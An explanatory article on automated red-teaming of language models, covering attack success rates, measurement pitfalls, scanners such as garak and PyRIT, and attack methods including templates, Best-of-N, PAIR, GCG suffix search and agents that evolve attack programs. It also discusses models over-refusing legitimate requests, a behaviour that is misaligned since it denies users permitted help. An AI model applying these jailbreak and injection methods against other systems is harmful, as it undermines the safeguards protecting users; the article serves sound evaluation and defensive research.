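# Automated red-team testing of language models on GPU workers: what it measures and how to read the results

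## What an automated red-team test is

Automated red-teaming tests an AI system by attacking it with software. The name comes from security exercises in which one group, the red team, plays the adversary. In the automated version, one program writes inputs meant to make the system break its rules, and another checks whether each attack worked. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) lists the three usual components: an attack model (the attacker), the AI application under evaluation (the target) and a judge model (the judge).

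Red-teaming used to produce mainly descriptions of what went wrong, but it increasingly produces a number called the attack success rate. This is the share of attacks that the judge counts as successful. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, trace that shift and argue that people often draw conclusions that the number does not support. Understanding why requires some knowledge of how the target produces an answer.

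### How a language model answers and refuses

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software running the model picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. The pick is usually a random draw, called sampling, so the same question can get different answers. Developers can adjust the draw through settings. A low temperature favours the most likely tokens, and at temperature zero the software always picks the most likely one. Nucleus sampling draws only from the top tokens that together hold a set share of the probability, such as 95%.

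The probabilities come from the model's parameters, or weights, which are numbers set during training. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and most of those parameters are used to calculate every token. Graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out thousands of arithmetic operations at once, make this calculation fast enough to be useful. In a large test, a queue distributes work to GPU workers, which are processes that each use one or more GPUs.

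The same weights also produce refusals. Once a model can continue text, its developer trains it further on examples of how to respond, some of which pair a harmful request with a refusal. Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025) describe one version of this step in *Active Attacks*. They collected prompts that had drawn harmful answers from four small models, instructed each model to write refusals to those prompts, and then trained it to give the refusals without the instruction. On average, the models withstood about 40% of attacks before this training and 99.7% after it. But the protection depended on which attacks the training included. When they trained a model on prompts from an older attack method, 31% of the prompts from their new method still succeeded.

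Refusal is a learnt tendency, strongest for requests that resemble the training examples. A model may refuse a request in one wording and comply in another. Because its responses are sampled, it may even refuse and comply with the same wording. Testers therefore try each request many times.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply with a request it is trained to refuse. A prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions its developer or user did not authorise. The attacker can type this text into the conversation (direct injection) or hide it in material the model will read while doing a job for someone else (indirect injection). OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) gives an example of the indirect kind, in which an email or web page contains an instruction to upload sensitive data to an outside server. The user has asked for nothing harmful and may never see the instruction.

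Attackers also differ in their access to the target model. With white-box access, an attacker can read the model's weights and compute gradients, which show how a small change to the input would change the output. With black-box access, an attacker can only send inputs and read the outputs. A team that hosts a model on its own GPUs can run either kind of test, while someone attacking a commercial service from outside normally has only black-box access.

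### The loop

A test repeats one short cycle.

1. The tester chooses a goal: one harmful request or outcome that the attacker will try to obtain.
2. The attacker generates an input aimed at that goal.
3. The target receives the input and returns a response. One input and its one response make up an attempt.
4. The judge holds the response against the goal and decides whether the attack succeeded.
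5. The software records the goal, the input, the response, the verdict and the settings in force.
6. The attacker tries the same goal again, or it stops and the next goal begins.

Methods differ most in step 6. Some attackers simply send another input, while adaptive ones revise their wording based on the last response. The stopping rule also varies. Many tests use early stopping, which saves computing time by dropping a goal as soon as one attempt succeeds.

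Chouldechova and colleagues put the cycle into symbols, which help in keeping track of what a result depends on. The target is a function *L* that turns a prompt *P* into a response *R* = *L*(*P*; φ), where φ stands for the settings: the temperature, the maximum length, the system prompt (standing instructions that the developer places before the user's message) and so on. An attack is a transformation τ that rewrites the original request *P* as a new prompt τ(*P*). The judge *J* returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. One attempt therefore produces the value

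*J*( *L*(τ(*P*); φ) ; *P* ).

The original request appears twice in the expression. The target sees only the rewritten version, but the judge has to compare the response with what the attacker originally wanted, because a response can comply with a disguised prompt and still contain nothing that serves the original request. The expression also shows that a score of 1 or 0 always depends on more than the target, since a different judge, rewriting or temperature could each change it.

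For example, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) ran the loop against three Anthropic models, Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, on a list of 7,826 goals. The attacker was an open-weight model running on local GPUs, with its refusals removed because an attacker that refuses to write attacks would spoil the measurement. The targets were black boxes accessed over the internet. In one of the four attack methods, the attacker read the target's latest refusal and rewrote the prompt, for up to 12 rounds in 8 parallel streams, stopping when an attack succeeded. A fast automatic scorer guided the search. Afterwards, a panel of five other models re-read every apparent success, and Franco counted only those that at least four judged harmful.

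That last stage changed the results a good deal. The panel upheld 94% of the attacks the scorer had counted as successes in one campaign and under 16% in another. Scores can be good enough for an attacker to use in choosing where to look next, yet still be a poor basis for a published success rate.

### Benchmarks and human red-teaming

A benchmark gives every model the same fixed set of prompts and scores the answers in a fixed way, so anyone can repeat the test. However, NVIDIA's *Defining LLM Red Teaming* points out that developers can patch a model against a public benchmark or train it on the prompts, so a perfect score does not show that the model is secure. A low score still reveals weaknesses.

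In Franco's tests, a fixed set of disguises found far fewer successful attacks than an adaptive search did. Six stock disguises, such as encodings and ciphers, each applied to all 7,826 goals, produced 80 confirmed successes against Opus 4.8 and 17 against Fable 5. A search that adapted its prompts to the target's responses, run once per goal, produced 667 and 393. Some of the gap is presumably because the search could send more inputs per goal. But most successful adaptive attacks took only one or two rounds of revision, so the extra inputs don't seem to be the main explanation.

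Adaptive testing makes targets harder to compare because the attacker composes different inputs for each one. Franco ran into a further problem when a stronger attacker model became available between the campaign against the two older models and the one against Fable 5.1. Strictly, the results from the two campaigns compare pairs of target and attacker rather than targets alone.

In practice the two kinds of test overlap. Chouldechova and colleagues remark that automation has brought red-teaming closer to safety benchmarking, and the software supports this. *When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) describes the pipeline common to several widely used vulnerability scanners: send a collection of adversarial prompts, record the responses, label each one automatically, and calculate a rate. When the prompts come from a stored list, this is more or less a benchmark made of attacks.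 An adaptive test usually keeps the goals fixed and varies the inputs. *AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) goes further by having the software write its own test cases from a broad risk category, such as hate speech, and add new attack methods that it finds in research papers.

Exploratory red-teaming by people has a different purpose from automated testing. NVIDIA's account, based on interviews with dozens of practitioners, describes it as a search for limits and novelty that doesn't aim to quantify security. A tester may sense that a model is about to refuse, back off, and try another angle, or may notice unexpected behaviour and pursue that instead. One failure is enough for this purpose, because it shows that the failure is possible. An automated judge checks for the outcome it was set up to detect, so it can log a strange response that causes some other harm as a failed attack.

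NVIDIA's account lists "manual" as one of the defining features of red-teaming, which would make "automated red-teaming" a contradiction in terms, but people use the term anyway. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) reports that the field has no consensus on the scope, structure or assessment criteria of red-teaming, so it is safer to ask what a given team did than to rely on the label.

### Origins and later changes

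Until the early 2020s, people wrote most of the attacks. Anthropic released 38,961 of them with *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022). Writing that many by hand is slow and expensive, and *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proposed having a language model write them.

The target was a chatbot based on Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters, and the attacker was Gopher with a different prompt. The attacker generated half a million questions that might open a conversation, and a smaller model flagged 18,444 of the chatbot's replies (3.7%) as offensive. The researchers then trained the attacker by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for questions that drew offensive replies, and in the most aggressive setting the share rose above 40%. Only the attacker had changed between the two tests. Its questions had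 also become repetitive, with 78% containing the word "invisible", because training had reinforced one theme that worked.

Lack of variety remained a problem for years. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* says that earlier automated methods tended either to repeat known strategies or to produce new ones that did not work. As late as 2025, Zhou and colleagues cited studies in which human experts did better than automated attacks.

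By 2026 that had changed, at least on tasks with a well-defined goal. OpenAI trained its attacker, GPT-Red, against a group of defending models that were also learning to resist, so it had to keep finding new attacks. GPT-Red attacked GPT-5.1 in indirect-injection scenarios absent from its training and succeeded in 84% of them, while human testers succeeded in 13%. In November Anthropic described Anvil, a system that uses the company's Claude model to search autonomously for jailbreaks (Skye and Eam, *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing*, 2026). *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (智东西, 2026), a Chinese news article on the system, reports that in biosecurity Anvil found a more serious jailbreak than human testers had in 23 of 24 test combinations and matched them in the other. In a test for leaks of the model's reasoning, Anvil needed 435 requests to find the first substantial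 leak, while human experts had needed about 102,200.

The targets have also changed. Perez and colleagues mostly looked for offensive remarks from a chatbot. Many targets are now agents that read files, browse and make purchases, so a successful attack can result in an action instead of a remark. OpenAI let GPT-Red practise on a simulation, then had it attack a working AI-run vending machine in the company's office. GPT-Red cut prices and cancelled another customer's order.

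People still red-team models too. OpenAI runs human red-teaming alongside GPT-Red, and Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports $300,000 in prize money for people who find ways to jailbreak leading companies' models. Perez and colleagues found an early hint that human and automated red-teaming find different things. They compared their automated questions with a set written by paid human adversaries, and 36% of the human questions were themselves offensive, against 2.3% to 19% of the automated ones.

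### An example: 200 goals, 2,000 responses

Most automated tests are smaller than these, and an invented example of ordinary size can illustrate the problems of reading a result. A team has built an assistant on a model with 8 billion parameters and wants to decide whether to release it. The team writes 200 goals. The attacker makes 10 attempts at each goal, even if an early one succeeds, because the team has switched off early stopping. This produces 2,000 responses. The judge flags 12 of them as attack successes, spread over 8 goals.

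With early stopping, each goal could have had at most one flag. Here at least one goal has more than one, so the rate of flagged responses differs considerably from the rate of flagged goals, and the team can report either. Nobody has yet read the 12 flagged responses to see whether they contain anything harmful, or sampled the other 1,988 for successes that the judge missed. The remaining 192 goals produced no flag in 10 attempts each. The target may never comply with those requests, but a target that complied with a given request once in a hundred tries would also often produce no flag in 10 attempts. All 2,000 responses come from one attacker and one set of settings, while the assistant's users, if the team releases it, will include people who try other methods and make more than 10 attempts.

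## What the test covers and what it leaves out

An assistant is a model plus the software around it, and a test can include all of that software or none of it. The team could draw different conclusions from the 2,000 responses in the example depending on whether they came from the finished product or from the model alone.

### The model and the system around it

Most deployments begin with a system prompt, which can make a model stricter or more permissive. Many also add filters. An input filter can block a prompt before the model receives it, and an output filter can withhold the answer. These filters are often separately trained classifiers. Anthropic, for instance, trains the classifiers around Fable 5 to sort cybersecurity requests into four categories, from most clearly dangerous to most clearly benign, because it wants defenders to be able to search their own code for flaws. An attacker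 has to get past these classifiers as well as the model's own refusals.

Other components create more opportunities for attack. Retrieved documents can carry indirect injections, and tools allow a successful attack to result in an action. The code connecting the components can also have bugs, and might, for example, run every typed message through the input filter but skip the text of attachments.

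A service may also cap requests per minute or suspend an account that repeatedly triggers its filters. A tester whose account is exempt from these limits can send more attacks than most real attackers could. Without an exemption, a tester may get many error messages, which the software shouldn't record as refusals.

The target can also change without notice. A provider can update a model and keep its name, and a colleague can edit the system prompt during a run. Sending the same small set of prompts at the start and end of a run would reveal a large change, but probably not a small one, because answers to the same prompt vary anyway.

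*A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (Wang, Knight and colleagues, 2025) argues that red-teaming should aim at the safety of the whole system. That seems right for a release decision, because users will get the whole system. Testing the model separately is still useful for finding out which layer stops the attacks. If a filter stops nearly every attack but the model behind it would have complied with most of them, a single way around the filter could let many of them succeed.

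### Choosing what to attack

A team usually has up to four options.

| What the team attacks | What the test measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The live interface | How the whole service responds to an outside user on that day | Which layer stopped an attack; attacks that need more requests than the account allows |
| A staging copy (a private duplicate of the service) | Almost the same, with full logs and no risk to customers | Any difference from the live service, such as an older model or an empty document store |
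| The bare weights, on the team's own GPUs | The model's own refusals, under white-box or black-box attack | Filters, tools, retrieved documents and the code that connects them |
| A similar open model | Whether an attack works on a model of that kind | The target itself, since attacks don't always transfer and the target may have other weaknesses |

Members of Microsoft's AI Red Team prefer to test through the same screens that customers use. In *Red Teaming LLMs and GenAI with PyRIT*, an August 2025 episode of the Talk Python podcast, they explain that testers otherwise risk probing the wrong model version or missing faults in the connecting code. The episode also warns against treating the DeepSeek app and the downloadable DeepSeek weights as the same product. But a successful attack on a live service has real effects, which is presumably one reason OpenAI started GPT-Red on a simulated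 vending machine.

Published comparisons sometimes mix these options. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a safety index that tests proprietary models through their developers' own services but runs open-weight models locally without safety classifiers. The stated aim is to simulate what a motivated actor could do with each model, which is reasonable because anyone who downloads the weights can leave the filters out. But a proprietary model's score may partly reflect the service's filters, so the index can't show which developer trained its model to refuse more reliably. A company that runs an open model behind its own filter would need to test that combination itself.

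The team in the example can test the bare weights most easily because the model fits on one GPU. If they do, some of the 12 flagged responses might never have reached a user of the finished assistant, and none of the 2,000 attempts would have included an instruction hidden in a document.

### From threat model to test plan

A threat model describes an attacker's goals, knowledge, access and resources. Chouldechova and colleagues define one for jailbreaking that consists of the criteria for a successful attack, a distribution of goals, and the conditions under which the attacker works. A test plan replaces each of these with something that software can run: a judge for the criteria, a written list of goals for the distribution, and settings for the conditions. Each substitution can go wrong, and a fault in the list of goals will distort the result even if the judge makes no mistakes.

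The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises companies to write detailed scenarios that specify the attacker, the weakness, the technique, the stage of the attack and the likely impact. Suppose the assistant in the example can read a company's incoming email. In one scenario, a customer with a free account might want other customers' addresses. In another, a stranger with no account might email the company a message containing instructions for the assistant. The attack surface (the places where an attacker can get text into the system) is the chat window in the first scenario and the mailbox in the second. A test that only enters jailbreaks in the chat window would not cover the mailbox, however many it tries.

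The team then chooses harm categories. Artificial Analysis built its index alongside a taxonomy with five areas: cybersecurity, data protection, content, human-AI interaction and bias. It deliberately left most of the taxonomy, including bias and data privacy, out of the first version of the index and concentrated on harms that nearly everyone condemns, such as help with weapons or child abuse. A model could therefore do very well on the index and still leak personal data.

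How to read the rate depends on where the goals come from. If the team samples them from harmful requests that real users have sent, the rate gives some indication of how the model behaves in use, whereas a rate based on ten goals written for each category mostly reflects those particular goals. It's also hard to make the categories equally difficult. Chouldechova and colleagues compare the problem to setting a beginner's test on adult content and a graduate-level test on hate speech, then concluding from the scores that the model is weaker on hate speech.

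The remaining choices allow a large number of possible tests. In *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026) list attacks through tools, messages between agents, images, audio, and languages with little training data, where refusal training tends to be weakest. Their company, Dreadnode, sells red-teaming software with more than 45 attack methods and 450 transforms (ways of rewriting a prompt). Pairing each method with each transform would give over 20,000 combinations for a single goal.

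No team can run all of that, so it has to choose what to test within its query budget, the number of inputs the attacker may send. The example uses 2,000 inputs on 200 goals in one language through one surface. Testing three languages and two surfaces, with 10 attempts at each combination of goal, language and surface, would take 12,000 inputs. With only 2,000, each combination would get fewer than two attempts on average. An attack that builds up over five turns also uses five inputs instead of one. Limiting the test to one turn saves money, but the team won't learn what happens after the target asks a clarifying question.

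### What the scanners and the OWASP manual provide

Ready-made scanners automate much of this work, and their default settings then determine many of the choices. Dheekonda and colleagues count garak and PyRIT among the most widely adopted scanners.

NVIDIA's project page, *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*, lists more than 190 probes for version 0.18.0, the current version in early December 2026. A probe sends prompts designed to cause a particular kind of failure. Optional modules called buffs alter the prompts before they reach the target, for example by translating or encoding them. A detector checks each response for that failure, and an evaluator turns the results into a score. In the terms used so far, probes and buffs are the attacker and detectors are the judge. Confusingly, a "generator" in garak is the connection to the target.

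By default, garak runs every active probe and collects five responses to each prompt. It reports the number of acceptable responses out of the total, so a default result of 840/840 would come from 168 prompts with five responses each. NVIDIA's *CLI reference for garak* lists options for changing the number of responses, the random seed and the pass threshold.

The probes are organized by attack technique rather than by harm. NVIDIA's *Writing a Probe* tells contributors to name a probe after its method, not the attacker's goal. This makes methods easy to reuse, but a long list of completed probes doesn't show which harms were covered. NVIDIA's *Context-Aware Scanning (CAS)* describes an extension, still experimental in July 2026, that begins to address this gap by letting testers specify the attacker's goal. The extension also records how the target responds without an attack. If the target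 already complies with the plain request, its compliance under attack doesn't show that the attack had any effect.

Microsoft's *PyRIT* (Python Risk Identification Tool), at version 1.2.1 in early December 2026, combines a command-line scanner, a graphical interface and a programming framework. A scan needs a target, a configuration and a scenario, which Microsoft's *PyRIT Scanner* defines as a reusable package of attack strategies, datasets and scoring. Strategies determine how attacks run and datasets determine what the scan tests, according to Microsoft's *Common Scenario Parameters*. Users can vary the two independently. Microsoft's documentation suggests scenarios ranging from a "vibe check" on a few random prompts to a test with every available strategy, so a team's statement that it "ran PyRIT" gives little idea of what the test covered.

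Both tools can attack a complete application as well as a bare model, and PyRIT can also operate a web browser. But the user has to set this up, and neither tool comes with a threat model for the user's product.

OWASP, a nonprofit that develops software security guidance, describes a much broader process in its *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (October 20, 2026). The eight phases are planning, reconnaissance, attack surface mapping, exploitation, persistence, impact assessment, reporting and remediation. The manual covers models, applications, multimodal interfaces and agents, and calls for reproducible findings and measurable outcomes.

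NeuralTrust (2026), a security vendor that contributed to the manual, describes the phases in more detail, based on the draft released for comment in July. In the mapping phase, testers list every point where someone could reach or influence the system, then match known threats to those points to produce a test plan. In persistence testing, they check whether an attack can outlast one chat session, for instance by corrupting an agent's memory. During remediation, the team turns successful attacks into regression tests, which it reruns whenever the system changes. The automated loop of attacker, target and judge is used mainly in the exploitation phase and to produce numbers for the report, so a team that only runs a scanner skips most of the other phases.

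### Goals that are not harmful

Someone also needs to read the goals before the attacks begin. Chouldechova and colleagues reexamined 160 prompts from an earlier jailbreak study. Its researchers had written ten prompts for each of 16 categories, drawing on the usage policies of companies such as OpenAI and Google. Even with no attack applied, the judge had counted 31% to 52% of the prompts as successes, depending on the model, and 80% to 94% in some categories. Either the models were very unsafe or something was wrong with the prompts.

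In the earlier study, attacks succeeded most often in the Political Activities category, with a success rate over 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The study presented this as a failure to uphold OpenAI's explicit ban. The Microsoft-led team checked the category's ten prompts against the policy text that was probably in force at the time. Answering one of them would clearly have violated the policy, answering seven would have been borderline, and answering the other two would not have violated it.

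Most of the prompts are questions about whether the model can do something, and answering "yes" is not the same as doing it. The policy was narrower than the category's name suggests. It banned campaign material personalised to or aimed at particular demographic groups, so a generic phone script for a candidate might be allowed. Two prompts didn't mention politics, and a model could reasonably read them as requests for help with marketing.

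The earlier study published example responses from Meta's Llama 3 to ten requests. The model refused the one request that clearly broke the rules, a question about targeting undecided voters with AI-generated messages, and gave some kind of answer to the other nine. Three of those answers mainly asked for more information. A judge that counted every response except a refusal as a successful attack would give the model an attack success rate of 90%, even though it refused the only clear violation.

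A high failure rate is weak evidence that a model is unsafe if the test list includes harmless questions and counts answering them as failures. The rate depends heavily on how many harmless questions the list contains, and adding more would raise it. Comparing two models on the same list doesn't solve the problem, because the model with the lower rate may just refuse more harmless questions.

The audit covers only ten prompts in depth, and several of its verdicts depend on whether explaining how to do something counts as "facilitating" it. OpenAI has also revised its policy several times since the audit. The practical lesson is to write down, for each goal, which rule a successful response would break and what that response would have to contain. Using an automated judge won't resolve disagreements among the test's planners about either point.

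### Refusals of legitimate requests

A target can pass any attack test by refusing everything. This flaw is easy to spot in most areas, but it is harder to spot in cybersecurity because attackers and defenders ask for many of the same things. For example, both use port scanners to find open ports on a network, which defenders may want to close and attackers may use to get in.

*How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes a test in which Scale AI, which sells red-teaming services to AI developers, ran 1,849 cyber-misuse prompts against six models in September 2026. People wrote the prompts, each a single message, to cover eight kinds of attacker capability and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. An automated judge marked a response as a violation if it was oriented toward attack and specific enough to act on. The worst model,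 which was open-weight, produced violations on 44% of the prompts, or roughly 810. Every closed frontier model stayed under 16%, and the best two stayed under 1%, or at most 18 prompts.

The gap is large, though some of it may come from filters around the closed models. The violation rates don't measure how well the best two models distinguish attackers from defenders, because a model that refused all 1,849 prompts would have scored 0%.

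Scale AI's scoring scheme rates the request and the response separately. Graders first score what the user asked for, using the prompt alone, because a dangerous answer can make an innocent question look malicious. They then score how much closer the response brought the user to causing harm, by asking what the user would still have to supply. Working code brings the user closer than an explanation does, because the user no longer has to write the code and only has to find a target.

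The two scores together determine whether a finding is critical (P0), high (P1) or medium (P2). The model fails if it gives even a little help with a clearly harmful request, but it can give more help with an innocent one. For example, providing a working attack scanner is a medium finding if the user asked for a way to check their own code, but a critical one if the user named a victim. The model also fails if it refuses a legitimate request. To test for this, the company writes four versions of a request on the same topic and checks that the model becomes more cautious as the risk rises.

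Oathout and colleagues also recommend testing models as coding agents that write and run code, and scoring whole conversations, because attackers split a job into harmless-looking pieces. The test used 1,849 single messages and did neither, so the published rates may understate what a patient attacker could get.

Other groups have built tests around the same difficulty. Scale Labs measured refusals of authorised defensive requests using 2,390 real interactions from a US collegiate cyber defence competition. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) presents a benchmark for chemistry, where the same answer can also serve research or harm. Artificial Analysis combines both kinds of error in one score, a weighted average of the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and the share of harmless ones that it answers, with more weight on the refusals.

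How to weight refusing harmful requests against answering harmless ones is a judgement about which error matters more, but almost any weighting is better than counting successful attacks alone. A model that refuses 99% of harmful requests but answers only 40% of harmless ones has a lower attack success rate than one that refuses 95% of harmful requests and answers 95% of harmless ones. With equal weights, the first model scores 69.5% and the second 95%.

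The test set in the example has 200 harmful goals and no harmless requests. If the team tightens the input filter because of the 12 flagged responses, a second run may well flag nothing, but the team couldn't tell from the results how many ordinary users the filter now blocks.

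## How adversarial prompts are generated

Attack methods differ mainly in how much feedback from the target they use while searching for wording that it will accept. Fixed templates use none. Other methods use the judge's verdict, the text of each reply or the gradients inside the model, and the most elaborate ones use records of hundreds of earlier attacks. More feedback generally leads to more successes, but it can require more access to the target, and it fits the attack more closely to that target.

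### Fixed templates

A template is a stored prompt with a blank for the harmful request. It may set the request in a story, give the model a persona, forbid the usual refusal phrases, or encode the request. The attacker fills in the blank, sends the prompt, and moves on to the next template regardless of the target's reply. This requires only black-box access, and each attempt takes one response and one verdict.

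Templates still work well on small open models. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) drew at random from eight templates and allowed up to ten attempts at each of 200 goals from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. At least one attempt succeeded against Qwen2.5-7B for 94% of the goals.

The strongest models resist static attacks much better. *OpenRT* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework with 37 attack methods and uses it to test 20 models. GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3-Max often kept the success rate of static attacks below 20%, while some adaptive methods exceeded 90% even against advanced models. Static attacks probably do worse because developers train their models on well-known patterns. This protection can be uneven. Against Grok 4.1 Fast, one multi-turn method succeeded 1.5% of the time, while another, in which several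 models plan the conversation together, succeeded 90.5% of the time.

### Random changes, many times over

Best-of-N jailbreaking uses random changes instead of stored patterns. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), Hughes, Price and colleagues randomly changed a harmful request in ways that left it readable, such as scrambling letters and switching capitals. If the judge marked the attempt as a failure, the software applied a new set of random changes to the original request. It continued until an attempt succeeded or it reached a limit, N. The method also works on images, by varying the font and position of the written request, and on speech, by varying pitch, speed and background noise. It needs only black-box access, and the only feedback it uses is the judge's verdict, which determines when it stops.

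The targets were the leading models of 2024. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a single attempt with the plain request succeeded on 0.6% of 159 HarmBench requests. The attack succeeded on 41% with 100 attempts per request and on 78% with up to 10,000. Hughes and colleagues fitted a power law to the increase in success with more attempts, though *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes the fit.

Two further experiments help explain why such a crude method works. The first compared it with sending the unchanged request 500 times. The altered prompts succeeded on 3.5 to 22 times as many requests, depending on the model, so the changes raise the success rate beyond what the target's own randomness produces. In the second, successful prompts were sent again and drew a harmful response only about 20% of the time. The search had usually found a wording that made compliance more likely, then happened to sample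 a harmful response.

A single rerun can mislead a team that turns successful attacks into regression tests. If a prompt works one time in five, rerunning it once will produce a refusal about 80% of the time, even if nobody has fixed anything.

Best-of-N works only if the attempts differ. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, found that this condition had failed in their own pipeline. One of their attacks produced the same prompt every time, and the target ran at temperature zero with a fixed seed, so the hundred attempts at each goal were one attempt repeated. The fault was not visible in the logs because every response was genuine. They recommend counting the distinct responses to each goal and dividing by N. After they raised the temperature, the median ratio was between 0.97 and 1.00 in their main tests. A low ratio can also come from a filter that blocks every attempt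 with the same stock message.

### Rewriting the prompt after each reply

Unlike Best-of-N, PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement) uses the target's refusals to revise the prompt, since a refusal often indicates what triggered it. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023) introduced the method, which uses a second language model as the attacker. The attacker starts with a goal and standing instructions for pursuing it. After each failed attempt, the software gives the attacker the prompt, the response and the judge's score, and the attacker writes a new prompt.

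The resulting prompt is written in ordinary language for one goal. Generating it requires only black-box access to the attacker and target models.

OpenAI tested how much this feedback helps. It had a language model try to make a target break its developer's instructions, either through independent attempts or by seeing each result before trying again. With the same number of queries, the attacker that saw its earlier results succeeded more often, and its advantage grew with the number of queries.

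PAIR depends heavily on the attacker model. A weak attacker may keep producing small variations on a failed idea. Its prompts can also drift from the goal until they request something harmless, which the target then provides. PAIR also starts from scratch on each goal, so the attacker may use queries to rediscover a trick it used on the previous one.

### Following the gradient

An attacker with white-box access can calculate which changes to the prompt are likely to help the attack. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) introduced the best-known method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). GCG leaves the harmful request unchanged and adds a short string of tokens, called a suffix, after it.

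The search needs something smoother to aim at than a verdict of success or failure. GCG therefore chooses a fixed opening phrase that signals agreement and tries to make the target likely to begin with it. A model that has begun to agree will often carry on, because each token depends on the ones before it. If *x* is the request, *s* the suffix and *a* the opening phrase, the search tries to minimise

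−log *p*(*a* | *x*, *s*),

which falls as the opening becomes more probable.

Tokens are discrete, so the attacker can't adjust one slightly along the gradient. It can only swap one token for another, using the gradient to estimate roughly which swaps would help. In the version Ehghaghi and colleagues ran, the suffix had 20 tokens. At each iteration, the software calculated the gradient once and used it to pick 256 promising replacements for each position, or 5,120 possible swaps. It then sampled 128 candidates, ran the model on each, and kept the suffix that made the opening most probable. Then the target generated a full response for the judge.

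The study ran this attack alongside PAIR and the eight templates on the same open models, with ten steps per goal. The figures are the share of HarmBench goals on which each attack succeeded.

| Target | Templates | PAIR | GCG |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 98% | 97% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 94% | 97% | 73% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 86% | 98% | 36% |
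| Qwen3, 4 billion, with extra safety training | 83% | 75% | 67% |

Ten steps is a short run for a gradient search, so the GCG figures are probably low. Even so, in the last two rows, extra safety training made the model harder to attack with PAIR but much easier to attack with GCG. A team that ran only one of these attacks could conclude that the training had helped or done harm, depending on which attack it ran.

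GCG's most obvious limitation is that it needs the target model's weights. Without them, an attacker has to optimise the suffix on a different model and hope that it transfers. Ehghaghi and colleagues tried suffixes from another open model on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, and the suffixes succeeded on 15% of the goals. The suffixes also tend to be meaningless strings, which a filter for improbable text may catch. Finally, the search only optimises the opening of the response, so a target can begin with the chosen phrase and then decline or give a useless answer.

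### Agents that revise the attack program

In all of these methods, people design the search and software runs it to find prompts. Two systems from 2026 let a language model change how the search works.

Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri (2026), in *AUTORISE*, gave a coding agent a single Python file containing a complete attack program. The initial program had nine techniques, along with settings for how often to use each one. In each cycle, the agent studies the latest results, proposes an explanation for them and edits the file. A separate program, which the agent may not change, then runs the attack for five minutes and calculates a score:

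*S* = 0.6 × success rate + 0.1 × (diversity + novelty + category coverage + target coverage).

Diversity measures how much the prompts differ from one another, and novelty is the share that don't closely resemble prompts from the previous three cycles. The two coverage terms reward success across different harms and targets. If the score beats the previous one, the software keeps the edit; otherwise it restores the old file. The agent also keeps notes so it can learn from rejected edits.

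The Microsoft team tested whether rewriting the program helps by running three agents for 30 cycles each against GPT-4.1. The first could change only numerical settings, the second could also add prompt templates, and the third could rewrite anything in the file. Their average success rates over the last 13 cycles were 46%, 64% and 79%, respectively. The comparison used only one target, which is no longer a current model, but the gaps are large.

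The agent's behaviour also depended on how well the target models resisted attack. Against four moderately resistant models, 90% of the successful attacks used techniques already in the initial program. Against GPT-5.4 and o4-mini, those techniques stalled at a success rate of 1% to 2%. The agent then wrote two new techniques, which accounted for 97% of its successes against those two models.

AutoRISE needs only black-box access and produces both a program and a collection of prompts. The prompts become less effective over time. The 200 saved from the run against GPT-5.4 and o4-mini succeeded 12.2% of the time against GPT-5.4 and 8.5% against GPT-5.2, which had not been a target during the search. A prompt that worked once also often failed on a second try, working again about 29% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 43% on o4-mini. The overall success rate stayed stable across reruns because different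 prompts succeeded each time.

*AGENTICRED* (Yuan, Nöther and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to design whole attack systems. It starts from an archive of two existing systems and their success rates. In each generation, the model writes several new systems, and the software tries them on a small set of goals. The best one then gets a full evaluation and joins the archive. Later systems also inherit a record of which prompts succeeded and which failed, so they can avoid repeating the failures.

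Within six generations, this process produced a system that succeeded on 96% of HarmBench goals against Llama-2-7B. Yuan and colleagues then tested the evolved systems on commercial models that were not used in the search. The systems succeeded on every goal against GPT-5.1, 88% against GPT-5.2 and fewer than half against Claude Haiku 4.5.

AgenticRed's result for GPT-5.2 is 88%, while the result for AutoRISE's saved prompts is 8.5%. AgenticRed's systems construct new attacks for each goal and can respond to what the target does, whereas the AutoRISE figure comes from replaying a fixed list. The studies also used different goals and judges. I expect the difference between a live search and a stored list explains much of the gap, though neither study tests this directly.

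AgenticRed still depends on human work. When Yuan and colleagues removed the stronger of the two systems from the initial archive, the search stopped improving after the second generation. Replacing the designing model, GPT-5, with DeepSeek-R1 also gave worse results. The designs also became similar, with attack templates and the same evolutionary operations appearing in all ten generations of one run. The designing model had presumably learnt these ideas from published red-teaming research and kept reusing them.

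### Training an attacker, and why it repeats itself

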